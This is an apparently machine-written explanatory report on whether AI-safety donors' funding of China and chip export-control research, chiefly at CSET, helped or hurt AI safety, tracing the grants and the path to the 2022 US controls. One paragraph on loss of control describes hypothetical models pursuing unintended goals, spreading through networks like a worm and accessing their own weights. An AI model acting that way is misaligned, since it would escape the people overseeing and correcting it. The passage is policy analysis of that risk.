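# Whether safety-funded research on competition with China helped or hurt AI safety

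## The dispute and the terms needed to follow it

Since 2019, foundations worried about catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) have paid Washington think tanks for work that included research on China, semiconductors and export controls. Some of the researchers later helped write US chip policy. Defenders of the spending say it slowed China's AI development, protected an American lead that gives developers time to work on safety, and produced tools for governing computing power. Critics say it contributed to a race between the United States and China and used safety money to support hawkish policy.

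The largest of these donors is Open Philanthropy, which took the name Coefficient Giving in late 2025. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna supply most of its money. Georgetown University opened its Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in 2019 with an Open Philanthropy grant, so CSET is the obvious example of a safety-funded think tank. The term means a policy research body that takes substantial money from donors whose stated aim is to reduce catastrophic risk from AI. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good, was an early source of money and people for the field. Critics often call the whole network "longtermist", after the view that protecting the long-term future is a key moral priority.

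### Why chips became the lever

AI developers work with three technical inputs: data, algorithms and compute, the processing power used to train and run models, which comes mostly from specialised chips. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) report in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that the compute behind notable AI systems doubled roughly every six months and grew 350-million-fold in 13 years. Chips improved far more slowly, with performance per dollar doubling every two to two and a half years, so most of the growth came from developers buying more of them. They kept buying because the returns were predictable. According to scaling laws, a model's error on its training task falls smoothly as compute, data and model size rise. These laws predict particular skills less well, and better algorithms can get more capability from the same hardware, so the number of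 chips a country has is only a rough measure of its strength in AI.

Compute is also the input that a government can most easily withhold. Anyone can copy a published algorithm or a leaked model with almost no effort, while a chip is a physical object with one location and a finite capacity. Sastry and colleagues add that large AI data centres are hard to hide, since they can draw tens of megawatts, and that regulators can count chips and measure their performance. Several of the lead authors worked at OpenAI or the Centre for the Governance of AI, and the paper argues for using compute as a policy tool. But its description of the supply chain matches what trade and security analysts outside that group report.

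That supply chain depends on a few companies. Nvidia, in California, designs most AI chips. Its share of AI accelerators was about 85 per cent in 2025–26, according to WireScreen's *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence*, a briefing from a commercial data vendor. Chip designers depend on software from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, all of which have most of their staff in the United States. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) fabricates about 90 per cent of leading-edge AI silicon, according to the same briefing. TSMC also mounts the processor beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that keeps a processor supplied with data. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* describes the capacity for that packaging step as "a critical chokepoint". Three firms make the memory. In 2023 the South Korean firms SK Hynix and Samsung held 53 and 38 per cent of the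 market and the American firm Micron held 9 per cent, according to *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

TSMC depends in turn on other companies' machines. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds the extreme ultraviolet lithography systems that print the finest circuit patterns, a technology that took decades and billions of dollars to develop. American firms such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA make other essential tools. An earlier CSIS analysis, *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, argued that no advanced chip factory anywhere could do without US technology, and that many also need the American supplier's engineers on site to keep the equipment running.

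A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain held by so few firms or countries that they can deny it to others. The United States holds some of these steps alone and shares the rest with Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan. If a buyer can get the same goods elsewhere, an American export control fails and American firms lose the sale. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Act of 2018* (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021) describes this weakness for Congress. Washington therefore has to persuade its allies to pass matching rules or find a legal way to bind their companies, and it has done both.

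### How an export control works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the president control exports of "dual-use" goods, meaning goods with both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. A company that wants to sell a chip abroad first checks the Commerce Control List, which describes controlled goods by their technical characteristics and gives the reason for controlling each. The chip's entry on the list and its destination determine whether the company needs a licence.

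If an export needs a licence, the outcome depends heavily on the policy that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies when it reviews applications. The controls of 7 October 2022 cut China off from the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. BIS reviewed applications under a "presumption of denial", meaning it would normally refuse them, and CSIS observed that this made the licence requirement a ban in practice. In January 2026 BIS moved chips at the level of Nvidia's H200 to case-by-case review for Chinese buyers, on condition that an independent laboratory in the United States tests them first. *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes the 25 per cent tariff that the administration paired with this change, which applies to the chips as they pass through the United States. Nvidia still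 needed a licence, but it had a better chance of getting one.

The Entity List restricts sales to particular buyers, namely foreign companies and people whom the US government considers a threat to its security or foreign policy. Sellers need a licence to supply them with controlled goods, and often with other goods too. The best-known case is the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. Listed companies can still receive large sales under licence. From November 2020 to April 2021, BIS approved 113 licences for sales to Huawei worth $61.4 billion, and 188 licences for sales to SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, worth $41.9 billion (Congressional Research Service, 2022). Companies can also avoid the restrictions by reorganising. Huawei sold its Honor business to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020, BIS did not list Honor, and American suppliers could deal with it again (Congressional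 Research Service, *U.S. Export Controls and China*, 2025).

The two lists would do little about a chip made in Taiwan if US law covered only US goods. The rules ordinarily cover goods of American origin, goods leaving the United States, and foreign goods with more than a set share of American content. Mondaq's legal briefing *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing* gives that share as 25 per cent, or 10 per cent for sanctioned destinations. The foreign direct product rule also covers products made wholly abroad, with no American parts, if the maker used certain American technology, software or equipment.

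Huawei, for example, designs a processor in China and sends the design to TSMC, which makes the chip in Taiwan using some American machines. Since BIS amended the rule in 2020, the use of those machines has been enough to put the chip under US jurisdiction, so TSMC needs an American licence to deliver it. TSMC could in principle ignore a foreign regulator, but it would then risk its own supply of American equipment, so the legal claim gets its force from the chokepoint. In October 2022 BIS applied the rule to advanced AI chips for any buyer in China. In December 2024 it extended the rule to foreign-made chipmaking machines that contain even one American chip. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* estimates that this covered virtually every such machine in the world, although for most types the restriction applied only to sales to named Chinese factories.

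### Chips and the machines that make them

The term "chip controls" covers two policies, and much confusion in the dispute comes from treating them as one. Controls on chips stop Chinese AI companies from buying finished processors, which affects their plans within months. Controls on chipmaking equipment stop Chinese factories from making comparable processors, and their effect builds over years.

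The October 2022 controls covered both AI chips and the tools used to make them. Nvidia then sold about 95 per cent of the AI chips bought in China. CSIS explained that banning only those sales would have given Chinese chip designers the customers and revenue they lacked, helping them catch up. The restrictions on design software, manufacturing equipment and the components needed to build that equipment were meant to prevent this. Many people support only one of these two kinds of control. Someone can oppose giving up Nvidia's Chinese revenue and still want to keep lithography machines out of Chinese factories, so a researcher who recommended equipment controls did not necessarily recommend a ban on chip sales.

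The two kinds of control also fail in different ways. In 2022 BIS set thresholds for a chip's processing power and for the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips, which was capped at 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia promptly built the A800 and H800 for China, with speeds of 400 and 300, and a year later BIS had to drop the speed test and rewrite the rule. For equipment, BIS set the limit for ordinary processors at roughly the 14 to 16 nanometre generation (smaller numbers mean more advanced chips). In September 2023 a Huawei phone appeared with a 7-nanometre processor that SMIC had made on older lithography machines by exposing each layer several times.

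By 2026 the administration had eased the review of chip sales, but that April a bipartisan group in Congress introduced a bill to tighten controls on chipmaking equipment and align them with Dutch and Japanese rules, according to *Congress Targets Advanced Chip-Making Equipment To Stifle Chinese Progress in AI Race* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank.

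### Compute governance, loss of control and race dynamics

Compute governance means using control over chips, or knowledge of them, to monitor, limit or verify AI development. Sastry and colleagues count export controls as one existing form of it. It is better to separate the two when judging whether safety money was well spent, because export controls depend on who the buyer is, while compute governance more broadly can apply to anyone. Denying chips to a rival leaves American laboratories as free as before, whereas President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required American companies to notify the government of any training run above 10²⁶ operations and to share their safety test results, but did not affect China's supply of chips. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

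The two overlap in practice. Until late 2026 a Chinese company could rent time on advanced chips in a third country, and BIS had advised that its rules did not cover selling computing capacity as a service, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes. A BIS rule of November 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that gives companies based in China, or in other countries under a US arms embargo, more than a set amount of compute. The threshold equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch conversion cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres now have to find out who owns their customers. The rule's purpose is denial, but the record-keeping resembles what a regulator would need to monitor large training runs by anyone.

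Export controls can also undermine compute governance. Sastry and colleagues warn that denying a rival chips can worsen geopolitical tension and strengthen its incentive to build its own chip industry. Any scheme that relied on the American chokepoint would not reach a China with its own chips. The usual reply is that China was already trying to build that industry, since its national semiconductor policy, which aims for a world-leading industry by 2030, dates from 2014.

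Loss of control is the risk that advanced AI systems act against human intentions and that nobody can stop or correct them. Sastry and colleagues describe future models that might pursue unintended goals and spread through computer networks like a worm. They think the danger may be greater for models that a company runs internally, which could have access to private code and to their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). An American company could cause this kind of accident as easily as a Chinese one. The US has mostly given other reasons for its chip policy, chiefly China's military use of commercial technology and American leadership in AI. Keeping chips from China directly affects the risk of losing control only if the accident would have happened there. Otherwise, it can affect that risk only through competition.

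Race dynamics are the pressure on rivals to cut safety effort in order to finish first. Suppose a developer wants three months to test a system before using it. It can run the tests and stay ahead if its nearest competitor is a year behind, but it would lose first place if the competitor is two months behind. The lead is the distance between the two, in time or capability. Defenders of the controls see them as a way to lengthen the lead. Critics answer that a frontrunner may use a longer lead to go faster, and that a rival under embargo has more reason to hurry. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in September 2022 that the United States should keep "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as AI. Taken literally, that aim includes no point at which the leader should stop extending its lead and use some of it for safety.

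### Four questions

Whether the research helped or hurt AI safety depends on the answers to four questions:

1. Did the research change policy?
2. Did the policy slow China?
3. Did a slower China make AI safer?
4. What did the work cost in rivalry, lost cooperation and credibility?

The defenders' main case holds only if the answer to each of the first three questions is yes. Whether the research changed policy depends on what would have happened without it. By 2020, well before the October 2022 controls, the first Trump administration had put Huawei on the Entity List and extended the direct product rule to cover it. If Washington would have written much the same rules without the research, the donors deserve little credit or blame for the rules' effects.

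Judging whether the policy slowed China also requires a comparison with a China that could buy freely, and specialists disagree. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* finds that the controls have made limited progress towards their goals and that Beijing's push for self-reliance has clearly accelerated. McGuire's testimony to a House committee, *Protecting the Foundation*, calls controls on chips and equipment one of the most powerful tools US policymakers have.

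A defence hawk and a safety donor can look at the same facts and disagree about whether slowing China made AI safer. The hawk's goal is to slow China. A donor who fears loss of control values the delay only if those in the lead use the time well or if it keeps a more reckless developer away from the frontier. A finding that the controls set Chinese laboratories back a year would therefore satisfy the hawk but not settle the question for the donor.

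The harms do not depend on whether the controls worked. China responded with its own export controls on raw materials for chipmaking, and would have had the same motive to do so whether or not its laboratories had fallen behind. A donor can also lose credibility by appearing to buy influence, even if the research it funded changed no rules.

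## Which grants paid for China research, and what the research said

Open Philanthropy chooses most of these grants, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, pays for most of them. Both publish a page for each award with its amount and purpose. These pages show how much each recipient got but give little detail about what research the money paid for, because the largest grants supported whole institutions and the stated purpose is often a single line.

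### The grants

Open Philanthropy's first and largest grant to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) provided $55 million over five years to launch the center, according to the foundation's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads the foundation's grantmaking on AI governance, announced the grant in February 2019 in *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank*. Open Philanthropy added $8 million in January 2021. A third grant that August provided $38.92 million over three years, according to Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)*.

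The three grants total $101.9 million. An article on CSET's website puts the third at $42 million and CSET's total funding by then at over $100 million. On either figure, one donor had supplied nearly all of CSET's money. At least one donor came from outside the AI safety field. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* page lists $2 million in November 2019 for CSET's programme on AI and cybersecurity.

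Jason Matheny ran IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, before he founded CSET. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2019 that it would have to reconsider its support for CSET if he left. He moved to the White House in early 2021, but the foundation renewed CSET's funding that August. Matheny then became president of RAND, a large research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, and the foundation backed him there.

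From April 2023, RAND received a series of gifts for Matheny to spend at his discretion. The first, $5.5 million, went to a technology policy training programme and a research fund, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*. In October 2023 RAND received another $10.5 million, which Matheny divided among those two uses plus RAND's graduate school and "a new research center focused on China studies", according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*. Good Ventures lists $2.5 million more in April 2024. Its *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* lists another $2.5 million in May 2025, with the China centre again one of four uses. Open Philanthropy also gave $6 million, which Matheny assigned to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center.

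Two other think tanks received several million dollars each. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), which is based in Washington and works mainly on defence, got $5.15 million over three years from July 2022, according to Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security — Work on AI Governance*. Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security — AI and Security Projects* lists $116,744 for work by the CNAS researcher Paul Scharre in October 2020.

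The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) began with money from Rethink Priorities, a think tank linked to effective altruism. Open Philanthropy had given Rethink Priorities $2.7 million in 2022 to study AI governance, as Matsakis (2023) reported in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*. Good Ventures later listed direct grants to IAPS of $3.01 million for January 2024 (*Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*) and $828,049 for that April. The largest grant was $11.5 million over two years from April 2025, according to Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)*.

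Only one of these grants has chip export controls as its stated purpose. In March 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, received $240,597. According to Good Ventures' *Institute for Security and Technology — AI Chip Export Control Initiative*, the money was for research and workshops on why compliance with the controls fails and how government agencies could enforce them together.

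| Recipient | Grants counted | Total | Stated link to China or chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | Three, 2019–2021 | $101.9 million | Security and AI in general; no breakdown |
| RAND | Five, from 2023 | $27.0 million | China centre is one of four uses of $13.0 million; no breakdown |
| IAPS | Three, 2024–2025 | $15.4 million | Compute governance is one of three fields |
| CNAS | Two, 2020 and 2022 | $5.3 million | None stated |
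| IST | One, 2025 | $0.24 million | All of it, for chip export enforcement |

These grants total about $149.8 million, of which the IST grant is 0.16 per cent. The total excludes a July 2024 gift to RAND, which later grant pages mention without an amount. It also excludes $10 million that RAND received in September 2025 for testing AI systems, which is listed in Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing* (2026), a machine-compiled copy of the funder's records.

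### How much went to China and chips

The share is between 0.16 and 100 per cent, and the grant pages do little to narrow that range. CSET matters most because it received two-thirds of the money. According to Open Philanthropy, it planned to assess technology in "countries of interest to U.S. policy communities". China was plainly the most important of these. The grant page describes seven founding staff. William Hannas had been the chief China science and technology analyst at the CIA's open-source branch, and Helen Toner had lived in Beijing to study Chinese AI. The other five had backgrounds in data science, law, cybersecurity and operations.

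CSET also worked on cybersecurity, the AI workforce and accidents in machine learning. If a tenth of its grant money went to work on China and chips, that would be about $10 million, and a third would be about $34 million. The grant pages are consistent with either figure. Counting CSET's publications by subject would help a little, but it would give a short brief the same weight as a year of data collection.

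The public pages also leave out money from other donors. In its 2024 *Request for proposals* on AI governance, Open Philanthropy offered to share applications with more than 20 other philanthropists, whom it expected to give over $50 million in total to the field that year. Some of that money may have paid for chip work. Adding up the grants in Open Philanthropy's own database therefore undercounts the money it influenced, and outsiders cannot work out by how much.

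### What the funder wanted

Open Philanthropy's case for CSET began with a worry about the officials CSET would advise. It agreed with *Technology Roulette*, a CNAS report by the former Navy secretary Richard Danzig, that the national security community was "often overly focused on technological superiority". A country with better technology than its rivals can still suffer accidents and what Danzig calls emergent effects, which are dangers that come from how a whole system behaves and can't be found by inspecting its parts. Danzig's example is the First World War. Open Philanthropy added arms races and first strikes by a country that fears losing its weapons, and argued that the single-minded pursuit of superiority could make such dangers much worse.

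On this account the donors were paying for advisers who would temper the rivalry. The foundation also listed the risks: useful advice might not yet be possible, the attention might bring premature regulation of AI, Matheny might leave, and a new organisation would have the usual troubles. Although the foundation had identified arms races as a danger, it did not list the harm that critics now allege, that a security think tank's research on China might itself intensify the competition.

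The October 2022 controls were already in force when Muehlhauser (2023) set out his own policy views in *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*. He stressed that he spoke for himself and not for the foundation. He also sat on the board of the AI developer Anthropic, without pay or shares. Hardware export controls are not among the twelve ideas, though people sometimes cite the list as evidence that he recommended them. He mentioned them in a footnote on options he had purposely left out, writing that they had "both pros and cons from my perspective".

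The benefit he named there was indirect. If China cannot buy the machines to build its own advanced chip industry, the world keeps a single supply chain, and governments can later attach safety measures to it. Several of his twelve ideas were such measures, and they applied to American as well as foreign companies. He wanted security features on advanced chips, a register of who holds them, and licences for anyone who assembles a very large number of them or trains a frontier model. He also proposed controls on exporting the most capable AI models to any country.

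In the same footnote Muehlhauser weakly opposed "US boosting", meaning subsidies for American chip factories or AI research, which he had weakly favoured a year earlier. He had come to think that they would probably bring transformative AI (systems that change the world on the scale of the industrial revolution) sooner, leaving less time to prepare. Someone with this view can accept holding China back and still oppose speeding America up. Most China hawks want both, so a safety donor and a hawk could favour the same grant for different reasons.

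Muehlhauser was later more positive about the controls. He listed the restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, with an "arguably", among examples of concrete progress on worst-case AI risks, alongside AI companies' safety policies and the network of government AI safety institutes. He credited such progress to dozens of people who had worked for years, mostly out of public view. The 2023 footnote had treated the controls only as a mixed policy that might support other measures.

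In late 2024 he wrote that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy, and that Open Philanthropy took such proposals to other donors. He thought good proposals of this kind were scarcer than money. Critics replied that Good Ventures still supplied almost all the money the foundation influenced, so its preferences shaped the field. Muehlhauser disputed their figure. The exchange makes it harder to see the foundation as a supporter of Republican China policy, but it is little evidence about the national security establishment, which has hawks in both parties.

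Open Philanthropy's 2024 call for proposals did not list competition with China among its six subjects, though one was international governance, including cooperation among the leading states. The seven examples it gave of the research it wanted included CSET's *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* and the CNAS report *Secure, Governable Chips*. The foundation, by then renamed Coefficient Giving, closed the call on 25 January 2026. It expected its giving on AI governance to keep growing that year, but wanted its staff to spend more time looking for neglected problems and less on sorting applications.

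### What CSET published

Some of CSET's research argued for controls, including its best-known papers, by Saif Khan and his colleagues, on chipmaking equipment. The next section covers their path into government. Other papers warned about China without focusing on chips. *China's Access to Foreign AI Technology* (2019), by Hannas and Huey-meei Chang, described a large Chinese effort to acquire foreign research by legal and illegal means.

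CSET also tried to correct exaggerated claims about China. In *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* (2019), Ashwin Acharya and Zachary Arnold examined the belief that the Chinese government was putting tens of billions of dollars a year into AI research. Using public documents, they estimated that it spent a few billion dollars in 2018. They had only low to moderate confidence in that number, but more confidence that the total was not in the tens of billions. Their estimate was of the same order as the US government's planned spending. This mattered because people who wanted an American crash programme often argued that Beijing was vastly outspending Washington.

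Toner made a similar case about capability. In *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* (2023), an article for *Foreign Affairs*, she and two academics, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding, disputed the claim that regulating American AI companies would let China take the lead. They argued that the United States had room to regulate because Chinese language models were well behind American ones, and Chinese laboratories relied heavily on foreign research and were held back by censorship and a shortage of advanced chips. The shortage came partly from the export controls, so this argument for calm depended in part on the success of a hawkish policy. It was also based on the models of early 2023 and would need new evidence to hold in 2026.

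*AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers* (2019), by Andrew Imbrie and Elsa Kania, discusses practical ways the United States could use diplomacy to work with China and Russia on AI safety while competing with them and guarding against the loss of sensitive technology. This is close to what Open Philanthropy said it wanted when it made the grant that founded CSET.

A single paper could also support opposing views. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), by Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy, used Chinese military purchasing records to estimate that the military spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. That was roughly in line with American military spending on AI, so the estimate did not support claims of a runaway Chinese build-up. But the paper also found that US export controls and sanctions named only 8 per cent of the 273 suppliers it identified. A reader who wanted tighter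 controls could cite the supplier finding and ignore the spending estimate.

People in the effective altruism movement still disagree about CSET's overall effect. Some remember it as a calming influence, because its researchers thought false fears made an arms race more likely and tried to correct them. They concede that the work on export controls is harder to classify, and recall that some supporters liked the controls because they set China back without speeding up American AI. Others regard the controls as the central example of hawkishness and say the aim was always to beat China. Both groups are describing real papers, but the research on spending and capability mostly gave officials a reason to do less, while the research on chips gave them something specific to do. A recommendation that an agency can turn into a rule is more likely to have a visible effect.

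### The charge of diversion

Even some people who share the donors' worries about AI say that the "national security angle" on AI safety absorbed money meant for preventing catastrophe. They suspect that the phrase means containing China, with some mild benefit to safety as a side effect. They also complain that outsiders can rarely tell what a particular grant to a security think tank pays for, and they are right about this, as the CSET and RAND grants show.

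The grant to the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) is the clearest evidence in their favour. Good Ventures files it under potential risks from advanced AI. IST's announcement of the project, *IST Launching AI Chip Export Control Initiative with Support from Open Philanthropy* (2025), mentioned malicious actors and threats to "U.S. national security and competitiveness", but not loss of control or any other catastrophe that AI itself might cause. IST may have chosen its words for its audience in Washington. But if the donors' reasons never reach that audience, officials will hear only the case for competition.

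The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, has a similar agenda. It supports stricter enforcement of chip controls, a foundation to assist BIS, and chips that stop working in unauthorised countries. According to Matsakis, Open Philanthropy had funded the Center for AI Safety, but the people who worried about the Action Fund's agenda did not claim that Open Philanthropy had paid for it. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Campos and Schiff, lists export controls among the policies that the movement has encouraged its members to advance, along with regulation and independent audits.

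CSET did not divert its grants in the strict sense of spending money given for one purpose on another. Open Philanthropy set out in 2019 to fund a think tank on "national and international security" and praised the founding team Matheny had assembled, which included people from intelligence and defence. It gave CSET two further grants in 2021. CSET's work on chips fell within the terms Open Philanthropy had written.

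A weaker version of the charge is that the CSET grants left less money for other safety work. Open Philanthropy had spent more than $330 million on AI risk by October 2023, according to Matsakis, and the CSET grants made up as much as 31 per cent of that. In 2024 Open Philanthropy estimated that all philanthropy aimed at catastrophic AI risk was probably under $200 million a year, called the field "very funding-constrained" and warned that it would have to leave some good proposals unfunded. By October 2024 its staff could not keep up with applications and had raised the bar for them. Funding one large security think tank therefore did reduce what was available for other safety work. Whether that was justified depends on CSET's effect on policy and on how much of its budget went to research on China, which the grant pages don't state.

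### Money for dialogue

The same donors also paid for contact with China, in much smaller amounts. Open Philanthropy gave CNAS $101,187 over 18 months for a working group of American, Russian, Chinese and European experts to study confidence-building measures (steps that states take to avoid fighting by mistake) for military uses of AI. It also made two grants totalling $1,167,513 to the Safe AI Forum. The stated purpose is only "work on AI policy", but the Forum organises the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together Chinese and Western scientists. Longterm Wiki's *Centre for International Governance Innovation — Global AI Risks Initiative* lists $300,000 in July 2024 for a project at a Canadian think tank that promotes international cooperation on AI risk.

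These grants total about $1.57 million, even if all of the Forum's money is counted as funding for dialogue. None of them went to a safety laboratory in China. The list is probably incomplete, since the same wiki's copy of the foundation's database lists 2,625 grants across all its causes. Among other donors, the Carnegie Corporation, a New York foundation, supported a CNAS project on how to bring the United States and China back to talks on economic issues. At least one other fund concerned with catastrophic risk has paid for US–China discussions of AI and arms control.

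Which of the two kinds of spending was larger depends on what one counts. The dialogue grants are about six and a half times the size of the one grant labelled for chip enforcement, but they are 1.5 per cent of what CSET received. Part of CSET's money paid for research like Imbrie and Kania's, which favoured engagement. If only a tenth of CSET's grants went to work on China and chips, the lower of the two illustrative figures above, that work would still have received about six and a half times as much as all the dialogue grants listed here.

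## How the research reached the White House and became rules

In 2020 CSET published at least four papers on AI and chips. A year later Tarun Chhabra, Saif Khan and Ben Buchanan, who had written some of those papers, were working in the Biden White House, where they helped make the export controls of October 2022. The controls went further than most of the papers had advised, because they covered advanced chips as well as chipmaking equipment.

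### What the papers recommended

In *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Carrick Flynn examined which inputs to AI Washington could usefully control. He had come to CSET from the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, a centre of longtermist research. He rejected controls on general-purpose software because most of it was already free online and restrictions would drive foreign researchers away from American laboratories. He favoured controls on chipmaking equipment, a market in which American firms had a 47 per cent share, Japanese firms 30 per cent and Dutch firms 17 per cent. A single lithography machine cost $116 million, and he thought China would find such machines hard to copy or steal.

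Flynn advised against broad controls on AI chips for the time being, citing the Sunway TaihuLight supercomputer. After US controls stopped Intel from supplying its processors, China used locally designed ones, and the machine became the fastest in the world. Intel lost the sales, and Chinese designers gained money and experience. Flynn expected the same to happen with AI chips unless Washington first restricted the equipment needed to make substitutes and enforced those restrictions. Until then, he favored refusing chips only to particular users or for particular purposes.

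Jason Matheny had given the Commerce Department much the same advice a year earlier. Commerce had asked for comments on which emerging technologies to control, and Matheny (2019) replied on 10 January 2019, the month CSET opened. Flynn's paper repeats some of his sentences word for word. So CSET had reached its main conclusion about chips before most of the research that Open Philanthropy's grant paid for. The grant paid people to develop the argument and take it to officials.

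That April, Saif Khan and Flynn (2020) made the full case for equipment controls in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*. China was spending tens of billions of dollars on chip factories, but they argued that it could succeed only if the United States, Japan and the Netherlands kept selling it the machines. If the three refused, China would find it "nearly impossible" to build or maintain advanced factories for the foreseeable future. Only firms in the United States, Taiwan and South Korea could make state-of-the-art chips, and as long as that lasted, democracies could keep selling chips to China while refusing them for dangerous weapons and surveillance.

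Chhabra co-wrote *Agile Alliances* (Imbrie, Fedasiuk and colleagues, 2020), about how the United States could work with its allies on AI. It recommended that Washington and key allies agree on the terms for exporting leading-edge AI chips to China, according to WIRED's 2025 account of how officials made the controls, *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future*. This was not a call for a ban, since the agreed terms could be strict or loose. Buchanan's August 2020 paper came closer to the later policy. In WIRED's summary, he called computing power a key input to AI and warned that the United States was probably running out of time to restrain China's access to it.

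A later CSET policy brief, *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, gave a reason closer to the donors' own. It argued that if democracies controlled the production of advanced chips, they could ensure that the technologies that run on them were developed safely and ethically. That holds only if the democracies are careful themselves, and export controls do nothing to ensure that they are.

### From Georgetown to the White House

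Matheny urged the House Budget Committee in September 2020 to support allied controls on chipmaking equipment. Khan told the Senate in March 2021 that controls would help democracies lead in advanced chips. He also advised the government to look for ways to work with competitors, including China, to avoid races to the bottom. This advice was close to what Open Philanthropy had hoped CSET would say.

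Khan also co-wrote *AI Policy Levers* (Fischer, Leung and colleagues, 2021), a review of the US government's tools for shaping AI, which the Future of Humanity Institute published that month. Its acknowledgments thank Matheny, Flynn, Helen Toner and Open Philanthropy's Luke Muehlhauser for comments. The people recommending controls, Oxford's AI governance researchers and the main funder's head of AI grants were in direct contact with one another.

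Congress had meanwhile created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it, and Matheny was a member. The lawyer Hdeel Abdelhady quotes its recommendation for unilateral and multilateral export controls to protect American and allied advantages in AI hardware, particularly chipmaking equipment. The commission also wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced microelectronics.

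CSET aimed to supply the government with people as well as research, and *Agile Alliances* describes this aim as preparing "a generation of policymakers, analysts, and diplomats". The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a foreign policy think tank separate from the Carnegie Corporation, describes the posts that several of them took. Matheny became deputy assistant to the president for technology and national security, working for both the White House science office and the National Security Council (NSC), which coordinates foreign and defence policy for the president. Chhabra became the NSC's senior director for technology and national security. Chris McGuire, who had directed the commission's research and has since defended the controls before Congress, joined the NSC's technology team. Khan went to the NSC in April 2021, and Buchanan also worked on AI policy in the White House.

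### How officials made the October 2022 controls

WIRED's account draws on interviews with more than ten former officials and policy experts. The Wire China, a news magazine, spoke to more than two dozen current and former officials, and Carnegie's researchers interviewed 33 former members of the Biden administration. The three accounts agree on the main events, but some people, including Chhabra and McGuire, contributed to more than one. Carnegie's researchers warn that some interviewees may have exaggerated their own roles.

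Work on equipment controls began during Biden's presidential transition. McGuire and Chhabra led the search for chokepoints and for laws the government could use to control them. By the summer of 2021 the NSC's technology staff had written a strategy paper, which a committee of cabinet-level officials approved. A plan for the controls was ready late that year, and The Wire China reports that Biden had approved the controls by early 2022.

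The rule still took until October, largely because the agencies disagreed about how far to go. The NSC, the Pentagon and the State and Energy departments wanted broad restrictions. Treasury was the most vocal opponent, joined by the Commerce Department and the US Trade Representative. Treasury officials thought China would catch up anyway and that keeping it dependent on American technology would give Washington more leverage in later negotiations over AI. Matheny and Flynn had used much the same reasoning when they advised against controlling chips. But Carnegie's researchers cite CSET's work against Treasury's view, because it indicated that China lacked the expertise to build chipmaking equipment and so could not easily make its own chips.

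Biden sided with the NSC. He wanted narrow controls and told his staff to "use a scalpel", but he told them to "go for the jugular" in the broader economic and technological competition with China. Alan Estevez, who took charge of BIS in the spring of 2022, told WIRED that he and Chhabra argued all the time but were moving in the same direction. Several former officials credited Chhabra's determination and bureaucratic skill with getting the policy through.

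The timing of the controls was partly due to chance. Nvidia was preparing for full production of its H100 chip, and officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy it. On 2 August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and China responded with large military exercises. Former officials say this made it easier to act, although the controls were not a response to it. The government privately told Nvidia on 26 August that it could no longer sell its best AI chips to China without a licence, and published the full rules on 7 October. Japan and the Netherlands did not agree to restrict their own equipment makers until January 2023, so the United States acted alone at first.

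### Which officials had general AI in mind

The official reasons were China's military modernisation and its use of surveillance technology to abuse human rights. Some former officials, whom WIRED does not name, told the magazine that they were also thinking explicitly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system superior to humans across all intellectual fields. Others worried about specific uses of AI, such as propaganda, automated hacking and biological weapons. Some gave reasons with no direct link to AI, citing reports that a Chinese company may have used American software to design chips for a supercomputer that helped develop hypersonic missiles. Estevez thought that military planners would prefer an adversary with worse technology whether or not AI was about to change everything.

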